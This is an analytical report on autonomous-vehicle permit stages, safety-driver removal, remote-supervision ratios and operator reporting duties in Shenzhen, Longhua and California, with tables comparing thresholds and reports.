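Under the city's draft, a company submits a safety declaration, a third-party test report on the driving functions, and proof of at least 1,000 km on a closed course. The testers need to examine only 2% of the cars, with a minimum of one. Before carrying volunteers, each car must have driven 240 hours or 1,000 km on the roads in question. A car averaging 25 km/h covers 1,000 km in 40 hours, so the 240-hour option is almost irrelevant.

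To test without anyone in the driver's seat, the cars need 30,000 km of earlier testing and demonstration. To carry people or goods that way, they need another 10,000 km of driverless testing. The draft does not make clear whether each car must drive these distances or the fleet can combine its mileage. Ten cars that each drive 200 km a day would reach the first threshold in 150 days if each car must drive the full distance, or in 15 days if their mileage is combined. A company can start with up to 10 driverless passenger cars or 20 driverless goods vehicles, and each needs its own safety officer, who need not sit in the driver's seat.

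The draft also sorts roads into four levels of complexity. A company begins on the simplest and must pass a review by outside experts before it moves to the next. This prevents it from driving many kilometres on quiet roads and then going straight to the busiest ones.

In Longhua, a company that wants to charge fares must have tested or demonstrated its vehicles for at least 24 months and driven a million kilometres in self-driving mode, in China or abroad. It must also have driven 100,000 kilometres in Shenzhen and not have been at fault for any death or serious injury. The first fleet can have up to 30 vehicles.

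In Longhua, a company would have to complete a combined 5,000 km of paid rides with up to five cars before removing the driver from paid service. The cars would have to average at least 100 km between disengagements, meaning any switch from self-driving to human control. This requirement would give companies a reason to discourage precautionary takeovers. California has just stopped collecting disengagement reports because the DMV concluded that routine and precautionary takeovers offered no meaningful insight into safety. Longhua would also require one safety officer for every four driverless cars.

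| Stage | California | Shenzhen (city and Longhua drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV permit, valid anywhere in the state | City approval, starting on the simplest roads, after 1,000 km on a closed course and a third-party test |
| Free rides with a safety driver | CPUC pilot permit | 240 hours or 1,000 km per car on the same roads |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles (80,000 km) with a driver | 30,000 km and a driverless closed-course test; at most 10 passenger or 20 goods vehicles at first |
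| Driverless free rides | CPUC driverless pilot permit | 10,000 km of driverless testing |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC deployment permit for service with a driver | Longhua: 24 months, 1 million km in total and 100,000 km in Shenzhen; at most 30 vehicles at first |
| Driverless paid rides | 50,000 driverless miles, DMV deployment permit, CPUC driverless deployment permit | Longhua: 5,000 km of paid rides with a driver, or a record from another Shenzhen permit |
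| Adding vehicles | No starting limit among the DMV's announced criteria, but it can impose one for safety | City: after 1,000 clean driverless km. Longhua: after 20,000 clean km |
| Main safety document | Description of a safety case | Safety declaration, outside review of the plan and a test report |
| Who decides | DMV for driving, CPUC for passengers | City working group for testing; Longhua working group, led by the industry bureau, for paid service |

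Other large cities have given their pilots a firmer legal basis. *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (Zhai, 2025) reported that Wuhan's law on self-driving vehicles was due to take effect in March 2025 and Beijing's in April, while Guangzhou's was awaiting provincial approval. An auditor in those cities or in Shanghai should check the current permit rules for the figures in the right-hand column above, especially the distance for each stage, whether cars can pool that distance, and the first limit on fleet size.

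Companies can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to their test results. After Apollo Go's large driverless service in Wuhan caused a public argument about taxi drivers' livelihoods in 2024, Beijing and Guangzhou slowed their own plans. According to the digest published with Zhai's article, the industry called the following months a "policy cooling-off period".

### When driving more is both the evidence and the prize

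Most of these thresholds are distances, which a company with more cars covers faster. If each car again drives 200 km a day, a company with 100 cars would reach Longhua's million kilometres in 50 days, while a company with five would need more than two and a half years. The 24-month minimum reduces this advantage, because a company cannot shorten it by buying cars.

The link is closest where the reward is a larger fleet. Under the city's draft, a company can apply to add driverless cars after 1,000 km without a traffic violation or a crash that was mainly its fault. Ten cars would cover that distance in half a day. Longhua's threshold is 20,000 km, which 30 cars would cover in less than four days. If each of the 30 had driven 1,000 km of free rides in the district to qualify, they would already have 30,000 km between them and might meet the threshold immediately. The draft refers only to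 "related activities" in Longhua, so the district would have to decide whether free rides count.

The authorities would still have some control, because in both drafts the company must explain why it needs more cars. In Longhua, testers would examine 10% of the first batch of added vehicles. But a company that meets the distance condition this easily has mainly shown that it has cars and can keep them on the road.

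Permits in California depend less on distance. Under the DMV's announced criteria, a company that has driven the required 50,000 miles at each stage is not entitled to anything more for driving further. The extra miles still help it argue that its cars are safe, and they bring in fares once it has the permits to charge passengers.

Requirements for a clean record work like Guangzhou's subsidy thresholds, where the incentive is strongest just below the threshold. Suppose a company has driven 29,000 of the 30,000 km that Shenzhen would require before driverless testing, and then has a crash that is mainly its fault. If the authority restarts the count, the company loses 29,000 km, whereas the same crash after 1,000 km would lose it very little. The city's draft does not mention restarting the count, and an authority that wants candid reports should decide whether to do so before a company gets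 close to the threshold.

### Results from another city

A company that has already qualified in one place usually wants credit for it in the next, and Longhua's draft offers several kinds. For example, a company that has run paid rides with the same model on similar roads elsewhere in China, for at least 1,200 hours or 5,000 km, needs only 500 km of road testing per car in Longhua, instead of 1,000 km of free rides. It must submit an analysis showing that the roads are similar and a third-party report confirming that the cars are the same.

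A car that already has a permit from another Shenzhen district, and a clean record there, could start driverless paid service in Longhua without driving any qualifying distance in the district. The city's draft also supports recognition between districts, and Chongqing allows a simpler review for cars already tested for similar functions in other provinces. California lets companies count lorry mileage from other states, but Covington noted that 200,000 of the required million miles must be driven in California.

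When one district recognizes tests done in another, companies do not have to repeat them, and a fault in the driving software would probably appear in any district. But cars that drove safely in one district may encounter unfamiliar junctions or worse mobile coverage in the next, and a driverless car depends on its connection to remote staff. Longhua would require companies to check the signal before each driverless operation.

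Longhua would also let a newly registered local company that cannot yet meet the conditions use an affiliated company's record. This would make it easier for an operator to set up a subsidiary in the district, which suits the industry bureau that leads the working group. However, the subsidiary's own staff and control room might still be new.

Recognition may also make companies more reluctant to report crashes. If several districts rely on one district's record, a crash in that record can delay the company in all of them. Longhua addresses this by requiring a signed pledge that the documents from elsewhere are true and complete. The company must report any later change to them within three working days. If the pledge is false, the working group can inform the original authority and enter the company in the public credit system.

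### Moving back down

The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without taking away its permit. In November 2026, for example, it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo had announced a larger service area the month before.

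If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's driving permit, its CPUC passenger permit stops automatically. A partial ban like the one on freeways presumably leaves the passenger permit in place. Under Baker's proposal, CPUC staff could restore the passenger permit once the DMV had restored the driving permit and the company had shown it had solved the problem. San Francisco's transport agency and its airport wanted staff to have this power only for pilots with a safety driver, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading information.

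In Shenzhen, the city working group could move a company back to simpler roads, and would have to end testing of any car that ran a red light, drove the wrong way or was at fault in a serious crash. Longhua could shorten a company's hours, shrink its area, or suspend or end its permit, and false data would be grounds for ending it. Under the ministries' 2023 guide, by contrast, if investigators find a safety hazard after repeated violations or crashes, the carmaker and operator must stop using the version of the driving system involved in every car of the pilot that has it. This suits faults that identical cars share, but a company could lose the use of its whole fleet after reporting a few events.

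Under Longhua's draft, a company whose cars were at fault in a minor crash can still qualify for paid service if it makes the corrections that the authority requires. To add cars after the first 30, however, it needs 20,000 km without any at-fault crash, and the draft does not mention corrections at this stage. A company would therefore have the most to lose from reporting a crash honestly when it wants to add cars. The district could fix this by accepting corrections at that stage too, and by refusing more cars to a company that reported a crash late.

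## Deciding when the safety driver comes out

Removing the safety driver cuts a robotaxi's largest labour cost, but it also ends the company's record of human takeovers, which is the best early evidence of faults. Expansion starts to become profitable at about the same time, so whoever approves the removal has to consider the financial incentive and the lost evidence together.

### What a company saves

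Pony.ai reported record daily revenue of RMB 394 per car in Shenzhen. If a safety driver costs RMB 300 a shift and each car runs two shifts a day, the company would lose RMB 206 a day on each car at that revenue, before paying for electricity, cleaning or the car itself, and every extra car would add to the loss. If one remote employee on the same wage looked after three cars, staff would cost RMB 200 per car and leave RMB 194 for everything else. The wage is an assumption, but the change would turn a loss into a gain, before those other costs, at any wage between about RMB 200 and RMB 590 a shift.

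A car without a driver can also work longer hours. *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (Wang and Yu, 2025) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that by 2035 a robotaxi in China's largest cities would earn more than a ride-hailing car, partly because of those longer hours.

### What disappears from the record

According to the California DMV's statement of reasons, a test driver has to watch the road, the car's steering and braking, and the driving system's responses. A takeover can therefore reveal a mistake that the driving system has not detected.

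Removing the safety driver changes what gets recorded. A driverless car requests help from remote staff when its software detects a problem, such as a blocked lane, but not when the software makes an error with high confidence, such as classifying a closed lane as open. A safety driver would probably have braked, and the log would show a takeover. Without a driver, the first sign of the error may be an incident.

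Something like this may have happened on Highway 101. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo said the DMV's November 2026 freeway ban followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters". An auditor would want to know whether safety drivers had been taking over near roadworks before Waymo removed them.

The DMV objects that many takeovers are routine, which is a good reason not to rank companies by their totals. The logs can still be useful, because a company can sort its own takeovers by cause, road and software version.

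Some of the record is still kept where remote staff can control the car. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require cars to record remote commands and keep data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or failure. Shenzhen's draft rules would also require each car to identify whether a command came from the driver's seat, another seat or a remote desk.

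### Moving the person out of the car in stages

Chinese cities have often moved the safety officer out of the car in stages, which can run from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then the back seat, and finally a following car or a control room. Few cities use every stage. Jin (2022) reported in *自动驾驶商业化落地提速* that Beijing moved the officer to the passenger seat in April 2022, starting with 14 cars, and that applicants in Wuhan and in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, had to test first with someone in the driver's seat and then with no safety officer in the car.

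Wuxi's rules, *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*, divide road testing, demonstration application and demonstration operation into versions with and without a driver, and companies must go through them in order. Under these rules, a remotely driven car counts as driverless.

These steps make takeover rates hard to compare. Someone in the passenger seat may be able to stop the car but not steer it, so they tend to act later and less often than a driver. Someone in the back seat sees less of the road. The number of takeovers can therefore fall with each change of seat, even if the software has not improved. An authority that wants to measure progress should compare cars in which the person sits in the same seat.

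A company saves no wages by moving its employee from one seat to another. It pays the full cost of each step and gains only evidence and permission, so it has a reason to keep the steps short.

### How many cars one person may watch

Removing the safety driver starts to save money when one remote employee covers several cars. If remote staff earn as much as drivers and each covers *k* cars, the company saves 1 − 1/*k* of its drivers' wages.

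| Rule | Cars per remote officer | Drivers' wages saved |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen city draft, driverless testing and demonstration | 1 | None |
| Ministry of Transport guidelines, fully autonomous taxis | Up to 3 | 67% |
| Longhua district draft, paid service | 4 | 75% |

At the wage assumed above, going from three cars per worker to four would save RMB 50 per car per day. For 1,000 cars, that is about RMB 18 million a year, six times the most that Beijing E-Town pays a company for mileage. A city can therefore give an operator far more by loosening the staffing ratio than by paying a subsidy, and the benefit doesn't appear in its budget.

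Longhua's proposed ratio is looser than the ministry's, although the guidelines let local authorities set only stricter requirements. The district could reply that the guidelines cover approved vehicle models, not pilot cars on temporary plates. The guidelines also allow remote supervision only for "fully autonomous" taxis and require a safety officer on board "highly automated" ones. Under China's classification, today's robotaxis are highly automated because they can drive themselves only in a defined area. An auditor should ask the city which rules it thinks apply to its fleet.

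The ratio also gives little information about what remote staff do. In January 2025, more than two years after the first driverless permits, an institute under the transport ministry wrote that remote staff's operating procedures were still unclear and that companies' internal rules were incomplete. It made the comment in its drafting notes for a proposed industry standard, *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明* (交通运输部科学研究院, 2025). The standard would have remote officers check their console, network connection and cars before a shift, then watch the cars, take over or pull them over when something goes wrong, and record any problems. An employee of Apollo Go's operating company led the drafting of the chapter on work during the shift. The operator knows the job best, but it also benefits if the procedures let one person watch more cars.

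Assigning several cars to each remote officer works only if the cars need help at different times. In Apollo Go's Wuhan outage, a ratio of one officer to three cars would have left each officer with about three stranded cars at once and no working connection to them.

### California's single step

In California, a company goes from testing with a driver to testing without one in a single step. Neither the DMV nor the CPUC requires a period in between with someone in another seat. The state has limited the first driverless services in other ways. In June 2022, Cruise received the first CPUC permit to charge for driverless rides, which allowed it to use 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and not in heavy rain or fog, according to the CPUC. Waymo's permit, issued 14 months later, covered the whole city at all hours.

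San Francisco objected to the size of that step. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the city wanted new measures of driverless readiness, with 30 days for the public to review the data before each expansion. It also wanted to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to limit fleet growth to set increments. CPUC staff ruled that these were policy objections, not valid grounds for a protest.

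The city had documented driverless cars blocking traffic, and most of them were not Waymo's. But it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or had driven less, because the authority had not published how far each fleet had driven without a driver.

Before August 2023, California's fare rules let Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco with a safety driver on board but required its driverless rides to be free. Such a rule gives a company some income while it collects evidence from driverless rides, and it makes removing the driver early less profitable.

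### When each operator removed its drivers

The California DMV (2021) published the dates of Waymo's and Cruise's early permits. Waymo's driverless testing permit was the state's first, according to *California Permits Waymo to Test Driverless Autonomous Cars on Its Streets* (Shoot, 2018). The Pony.ai dates are from Wang and Yu. The dashes appear because Wang and Yu do not date Pony.ai's driverless tests separately.

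| Operator and place | Start with a driver | First driverless permit | Approval for paid driverless service | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California | 2014 | October 2018 | August 2023 | About 9 years |
| Cruise, California | 2015 | October 2020 | June 2022 | About 7 years |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan | September 2019 (test zone opens) | August 2022 | August 2022 | Under 3 years |
| Apollo Go, Yongchuan | June 2021 (district's first commercial service) | August 2022 | August 2022 | 14 months |
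| Pony.ai, Guangzhou | December 2018 | – | December 2023 | 5 years |
| Pony.ai, Beijing | May 2020 | – | August 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| Pony.ai, Shanghai | July 2021 | – | July 2025 | 4 years |
| Pony.ai, Shenzhen | May 2022 | – | January 2024 | 20 months |
| WeRide, California | Still testing in 2026 | | | |
| Tesla, California | 2016 (first reported miles) | None by February 2026 | None | |

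Cruise collected its first driverless fares within three weeks of its approval, according to The Robot Report. Four companies received Shanghai's first driverless licences in July 2024, a year before the city issued operating permits, according to China Daily's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025). WeRide has a large fleet elsewhere, but InsideEVs listed it in 2026 among the companies still testing in California. To add WeRide's Chinese cities to the table, an auditor would need the permit dates from each city's working group.

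Operators have published few test distances, mostly as company totals. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles (21 million km) before starting paid driverless service in California, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Jin reported that Baidu had driven more than 32 million km when it received its Wuhan and Yongchuan permits, but that figure covers all its test driving, so it doesn't measure how far Baidu's cars had driven on the streets where it removed the drivers.

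The dates also don't show how much each permit allowed. Apollo Go's first driverless area in Wuhan covered 13 square kilometres of a new town, with 40 km of roads, and the cars ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. According to Hubei Daily's *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* (2024), a year and a half later the company had 300 driverless cars there, running from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. and crossing the Yangtze. This growth is consistent with an incentive to save on wages, since Baidu could add those cars without hiring a driver for each one.

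### Did larger rewards bring drivers out sooner?

The dates do not support a simple link between subsidies and early removal of the safety driver. Wuhan and Yongchuan were first, and neither is known to pay per vehicle or per kilometre. Guangzhou, which offers up to RMB 50 million for 1,000 cars of one model, was the slowest of the Chinese cities in the table. Its plan dates from June 2025, 18 months after Pony.ai's driverless approval there. E-Town's current payment per kilometre dates from 2024, the year after Beijing approved Pony.ai's driverless rides. These payments could have caused the earlier decisions only if the company already expected the money.

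The influence could at least as plausibly run the other way, because a city has more reason to pay for large fleets once companies can run them without drivers. Access to roads may have mattered more than cash. By the end of 2023 Wuhan had opened more than 3,300 km of roads to testing, the most in China, according to Hubei Daily, which gave companies that wanted a large territory a good reason to go there first. But Wuhan is one city, and the effect of its roads can't be separated from that of its other attractions.

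Pony.ai started in Guangzhou, Beijing and Shenzhen over three and a half years, but all three cities approved its driverless service within five months, between August 2023 and January 2024. If local incentives had set the pace, the approvals would probably have been more spread out. The company's software may have become good enough at about that time, or the cities may have been following one another or the central government. The transport ministry's November 2023 guidelines came too late to explain Beijing's approval but might have encouraged the other two cities.

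Waymo's recent launches also suggest that experience matters. It planned to begin driverless rides in Denver about ten months after arriving (Metzger 2026, *No-mo drivers*), whereas it took four years to get a driverless testing permit in California. In San Diego, Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon drive without anyone at the wheel (Aere 2026, *Driverless rideshare company Waymo to soon begin autonomous rides in San Diego*). Public rides began there on 1 September (KGTV 2026, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*), 18 days after CPUC staff approved the larger service area.

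National policy doesn't explain the first removals of safety drivers in China, because Wuhan and Chongqing went further than the transport ministry. On 8 August 2022, the day before Jin's report on Baidu's permits, the ministry published a draft that would have required a driver in highly automated vehicles used for transport services. In Shenzhen, a city law allowed fully autonomous cars without drivers from 1 August 2022, but Pony.ai didn't get its commercial licence in the city's Bao'an district until January 2024.

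Only eight rows in the table have a complete interval, and they come from four companies. The table also leaves out nearly all of the more than 50 Chinese cities that have their own rules, including any that subsidized growth and kept safety drivers. A fair test would need the permit dates and payments of all those cities. Until someone collects them, any claim about whether subsidies speed up driver removal is a guess.

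### Tesla's drivers in California

Permit rules can hold back even a company with a strong reason to grow, as they did with Tesla in California. In February 2026 it held only the DMV's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and had not applied for more. Its Bay Area "robotaxi" was a chauffeur service whose human drivers used Tesla's driver-assistance software, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026).

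Tesla had reported 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016 and none since 2019, according to CBT News. That is about 1% of the 50,000 miles that the DMV now requires before driverless testing.

Keeping a driver in the car preserves evidence for the regulator only if the company has to report it. Tesla's drivers presumably take over from the software every day, but the company does not count these trips as autonomous testing, so the takeovers do not enter the California DMV's test data. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers the year to November 2025. Other companies logged most or all of those miles, which came with information on takeovers.

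### The case for removing drivers early

Safety drivers get worse at their job as the software improves. If a car needs help once every 10,000 km and averages 25 km/h, its driver waits 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, between emergencies. Few people can stay alert that long with nothing to do, so a company that relies on the driver as its last protection may have less protection than it thinks. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

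Some problems appear only when there is no safety driver in the car. A passenger may leave a door open, a police officer may need to move the car, or remote staff may get more requests than they can answer. A safety driver deals with these things without anyone recording them as faults. When the driver takes over, engineers also can't see what the car would have done next, so they have to simulate it.

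The European Transport Safety Council's *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles* (2023) gives the opposite view. Frank Mütze, a vehicle safety specialist at the council, argued that cars should keep a professional backup driver until someone proves they are safer without one.

That standard is hard to meet with test data alone, since some of the proof has to come from driverless cars. The need for that data justifies running a few driverless cars on easy roads, which is enough to find out what happens with doors, police officers and remote staff, but it does not justify taking the driver out of every car in the fleet. Boredom is a weaker argument for removing drivers. Bored drivers miss some emergencies, but that does not show that a car is safer with nobody in it, and companies can rotate drivers more often or use cameras to check their attention.

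### Keeping some drivers after removal

An authority can allow driverless service and still require the company to keep safety drivers in a small part of the fleet. Those cars would run the same software on the same roads, so the company would continue to record takeovers for each new version.

Ten such cars, each driving 200 km a day, would cover 730,000 km a year. A fault that made a driver take over once every 10,000 km would appear about every five days. At the wages assumed earlier, their drivers would cost about RMB 2.2 million a year ($320,000), or 1.5% of the fares from 1,000 cars earning the Shenzhen figure. A company with 1,000 cars could afford that, though it might be too much for one with 20.

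The company should not choose the routes, because it could keep the drivers on quiet streets. The authority could draw routes at random from the previous week's trips and ask for takeovers near roadworks, schools and other places where the software might make mistakes with high confidence. It should also ask which software version the drivers last tested before a removal. If the company updates the software on the day it removes the drivers, the takeover record comes from a different system than the one carrying passengers.

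## What operators must report in California

For more than a decade, California collected takeover records from companies testing self-driving cars on its roads and published them once a year. In 2026 the DMV replaced them with several narrower reports, and a company's permit determines which ones it files. Companies also report crashes to NHTSA and passenger trips to the CPUC.

### The annual disengagement report

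Each year, companies with a testing permit told the DMV how far their cars had driven in self-driving mode and the location and circumstances of each disengagement. The last published reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Companies left out simulations, private roads and driving in other states. They could also leave out cars running under a deployment permit, such as Waymo's paid robotaxis. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's hearing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so the disengagement reports probably missed most of the self-driving in the state.

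Under the legal definition, a disengagement was a switch out of self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take over immediately. The Robot Report explained that each company judged for itself whether safety had required a takeover. If a driver takes over because the car seems about to fail, and a simulation later suggests that the car would have handled the situation, one company might report the takeover and another might not. The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

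A company could also improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Suppose its software has one disengagement every 500 miles downtown and every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If the company drives 50,000 miles in each, it reports 105 disengagements, or one per 952 miles. If it uses the same software but drives 10,000 miles downtown and 90,000 in the suburbs, it reports 29, or one per 3,448 miles.

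People used the averages anyway. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, Uber's partner in a new robotaxi service, averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. A shift to harder roads could explain the whole fall, but so could worse software or more cautious drivers, and nobody can tell from the average which it was.

The individual entries were more useful. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) sorted 5,328 disengagements from California's early reports by cause and traced 64% to the machine-learning software that perceives the road and decides what the car does.

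### Why the DMV dropped it

Companies collectively opposed expanding the disengagement reports. They argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures largely capture the same situations, in which the driving system stops driving, and that disengagements are the least closely related to safety because so many are routine. The California DMV accepted this argument and ended the reports in April 2026.

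The companies were right that a published count can discourage early takeovers, as the threshold in Longhua's draft can. But the DMV could have kept the entries and required a reason for each, so that readers could set aside the routine ones. The DMV also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, although the legal definition already excluded takeovers unrelated to a failure or to safety. The new reports leave out precautionary takeovers, including those in which the driver noticed a mistake that the system had missed.

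### System failures with a driver on board

A company that tests with a safety driver must now file a monthly system failure report listing each takeover caused by a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. The rules in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* require the date and time of each takeover and its coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres). The company must also choose a cause from a list and describe it in language that a non-technical person can follow. The report is due on the first business day on or after the 15th of the next month, even if there were no failures.

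Companies must report every system failure, regardless of what a simulation later predicts. This closes one gap in the old report, but a company still has to decide whether a malfunction occurred. If the driver brakes because the software mistook a closed lane for an open one, the company could argue that it has nothing to report because no part broke.

The rules partly support a broader reading. They include situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the listed causes include construction, weather and other road users' actions as well as hardware and software faults. An auditor should ask each company for its written criteria for a malfunction and apply them to ten real takeovers.

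The required details do not include the software version. The DMV can ask for more information about any failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data recorded before it.

### Cars that stop and cannot continue

In driverless testing, nobody is in the driver's seat to take over, so the company reports vehicle immobilizations instead. A car is immobilized when it stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. Before this rule, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

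The company reports where and when the car stopped, the car's identification number, the speed limit, how long the car stood there, and who moved it and how. It also reports whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks. The report does not have to include why the car stopped. The DMV can find out by sending the company a formal notice or request for information, but it would first have to identify that stop among those reported.

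A car that stops in the road for a long time may not count as immobilized, because the definition covers only stops where someone had to retrieve or drive the car. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The Assembly's paper uses the outage as an example of immobilization but also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have been reportable. An authority that cares about blocked streets should count every stop longer than a set limit, such as five minutes.

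The company must also state whether several of its cars were stuck at once, but only if they blocked a lane within 50 metres of one another. A common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many vehicles at once, could stop 80 cars on 80 different streets without meeting that condition. An official could still spot it by sorting the file by time.

### Miles and hard braking

Companies must report how many miles each car drove in self-driving mode, so the DMV can calculate failures or stops per mile. It can't calculate these rates by type of road, because companies report the location of each failure but only the total miles driven. A company that moves its testing to the suburbs will appear to improve, as it did under the old system.

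The hard-braking report covers both kinds of testing. A company must report an event when the driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A braking rate of 5 m/s² is roughly half the maximum a car can manage on a dry road. The company must give the time and place, the car's identification number, the drop in speed, the peak braking rate, and the distance and closing speed to whatever the system was reacting to. It must also give the type of object, and officials can use the option "no recognized object" to find cars that brake for nothing.

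The DMV has good reason to collect data on hard braking. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes that companies reported to it from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited in the Assembly's paper. NHTSA also investigated Cruise after complaints about inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. However, the 35 mph limit excludes much of the driving in dense neighbourhoods, since California's default speed limit in business and residential districts is 25 mph.

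### Which reports apply to deployed fleets

The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the reports by permit:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, if a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over |
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
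| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Crashes | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |

A company reports less, and less often, once its cars carry paying passengers. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a driverless deployment permit to submit its hard-braking events, immobilizations and federal crash reports from the previous 12 months. Once it has the permit, it doesn't have to report hard braking by its paid fleet, although that fleet will probably drive far more miles than the test cars did.

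A paid driverless car can also malfunction without the DMV learning of it in a routine report. If a sensor fails and the car pulls into a parking bay, there is no system failure to report because nobody took over, and no immobilization because the car is not in a traffic lane. A company that keeps safety drivers in a few of its cars would have to report those cars' system failures monthly if they ran under its testing permit, so an authority that requires some cars to have safety drivers should specify which permit they run under.

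Waymo's robotaxis drove through construction zones, which led the California DMV to ban them from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The routine reports could have missed these incidents. If a paid robotaxi drives through a closed lane without crashing or getting stuck, the quarterly reports include only the miles it drove. The DMV would have to learn of the incident from the police, the public or the company.

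Reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December. The first, due on 30 September 2026, covered the quarter that ended that day, so a car that got stuck that evening could easily be missing from it. The California DMV does not specify in the rule whether such a stop belongs in the next report, so an auditor should check how each company handles the last few days of a quarter.

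### What the DMV cut after comments

The DMV published its draft rules in April 2025 and revised them twice in response to comments. Several of the changes reduced what companies have to explain:

| Proposal | Final rule | The DMV's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe all the causes of each hard-braking event and the remedy | Give the type of object only | Staff would have to review each event by hand |
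| Report hard braking whatever the speed limit | Report it only at limits of 35 mph or more | Harmless braking could mislead the public, and sudden braking is riskier on faster roads |
| Send a revised safety case within 10 business days of a material change | Send a description with an application, or on request | It was unclear what "material" meant, and the work would be a burden |
| Answer the DMV's questions by a fixed deadline | Answer in good faith within a reasonable time | Companies needed longer to investigate |
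| Give response times, locations and staff numbers for retrieving stopped cars | Describe the team's roles and responsibilities | The details change with the operation |

For the most part, companies must still report what a computer can extract from a log but no longer have to explain it. This makes large fleets cheaper to monitor, and the figures will probably be more consistent than written accounts. The DMV can still ask about particular incidents, but the same revision removed the fixed deadlines for answers. The DMV can demand information faster when it suspects an imminent hazard.

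The DMV made some concessions, but it kept the requirements to report crashes and system failures, which CBT News reported Tesla had opposed as burdensome. It also added several details to the immobilization report, including the questions about rail tracks and emergency scenes.

### Crash reports to NHTSA and the state

NHTSA has collected crash reports from self-driving companies since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which it amended in June 2025. The order covers a crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It reports less serious crashes once a month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

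NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. If these are withheld, a reader may learn that a car hit a post at 12 mph but not why it did.

California now requires companies to send the DMV the same reports they send NHTSA for crashes in the state, on the same deadlines, whichever permit they hold. Previously, only companies with testing permits had to report crashes to the DMV, but they had to report any collision that damaged property, however slightly. The change extended the duty to paid fleets and dropped the smallest crashes. Companies must send the full content of the federal report, so DMV staff should be able to read what NHTSA withholds from the public. State law also protects trade secrets in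 the DMV's files.

If NHTSA withdraws its order, companies must keep reporting to California on the June 2025 terms. If NHTSA loosens the order instead, California's requirements for deployed fleets may weaken too. The rule for those fleets refers to the June 2025 order "or the equivalent if such a requirement is revised", a phrase missing from the rule for test cars. A company could argue that a looser federal threshold would also apply to its deployed fleet in California.

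Companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before the Assembly's hearing in June 2026. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These counts are a poor measure of safety without the distance driven, which the new mileage reports will provide for California. Covington noted that the state's reports overlap with the federal ones, so adding the two together would count many crashes twice.

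### Trip data for the CPUC

Under the CPUC's 2020 decision on passenger service, companies file quarterly reports on where they pick up and drop off passengers, how far the cars drive with and without them, and how well they serve disabled people and poorer areas. The reports are meant for monitoring the service, but the data can also support safety work. Waymo carried passengers for 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles it drove, so passenger miles alone understate how much its cars expose other road users to traffic.

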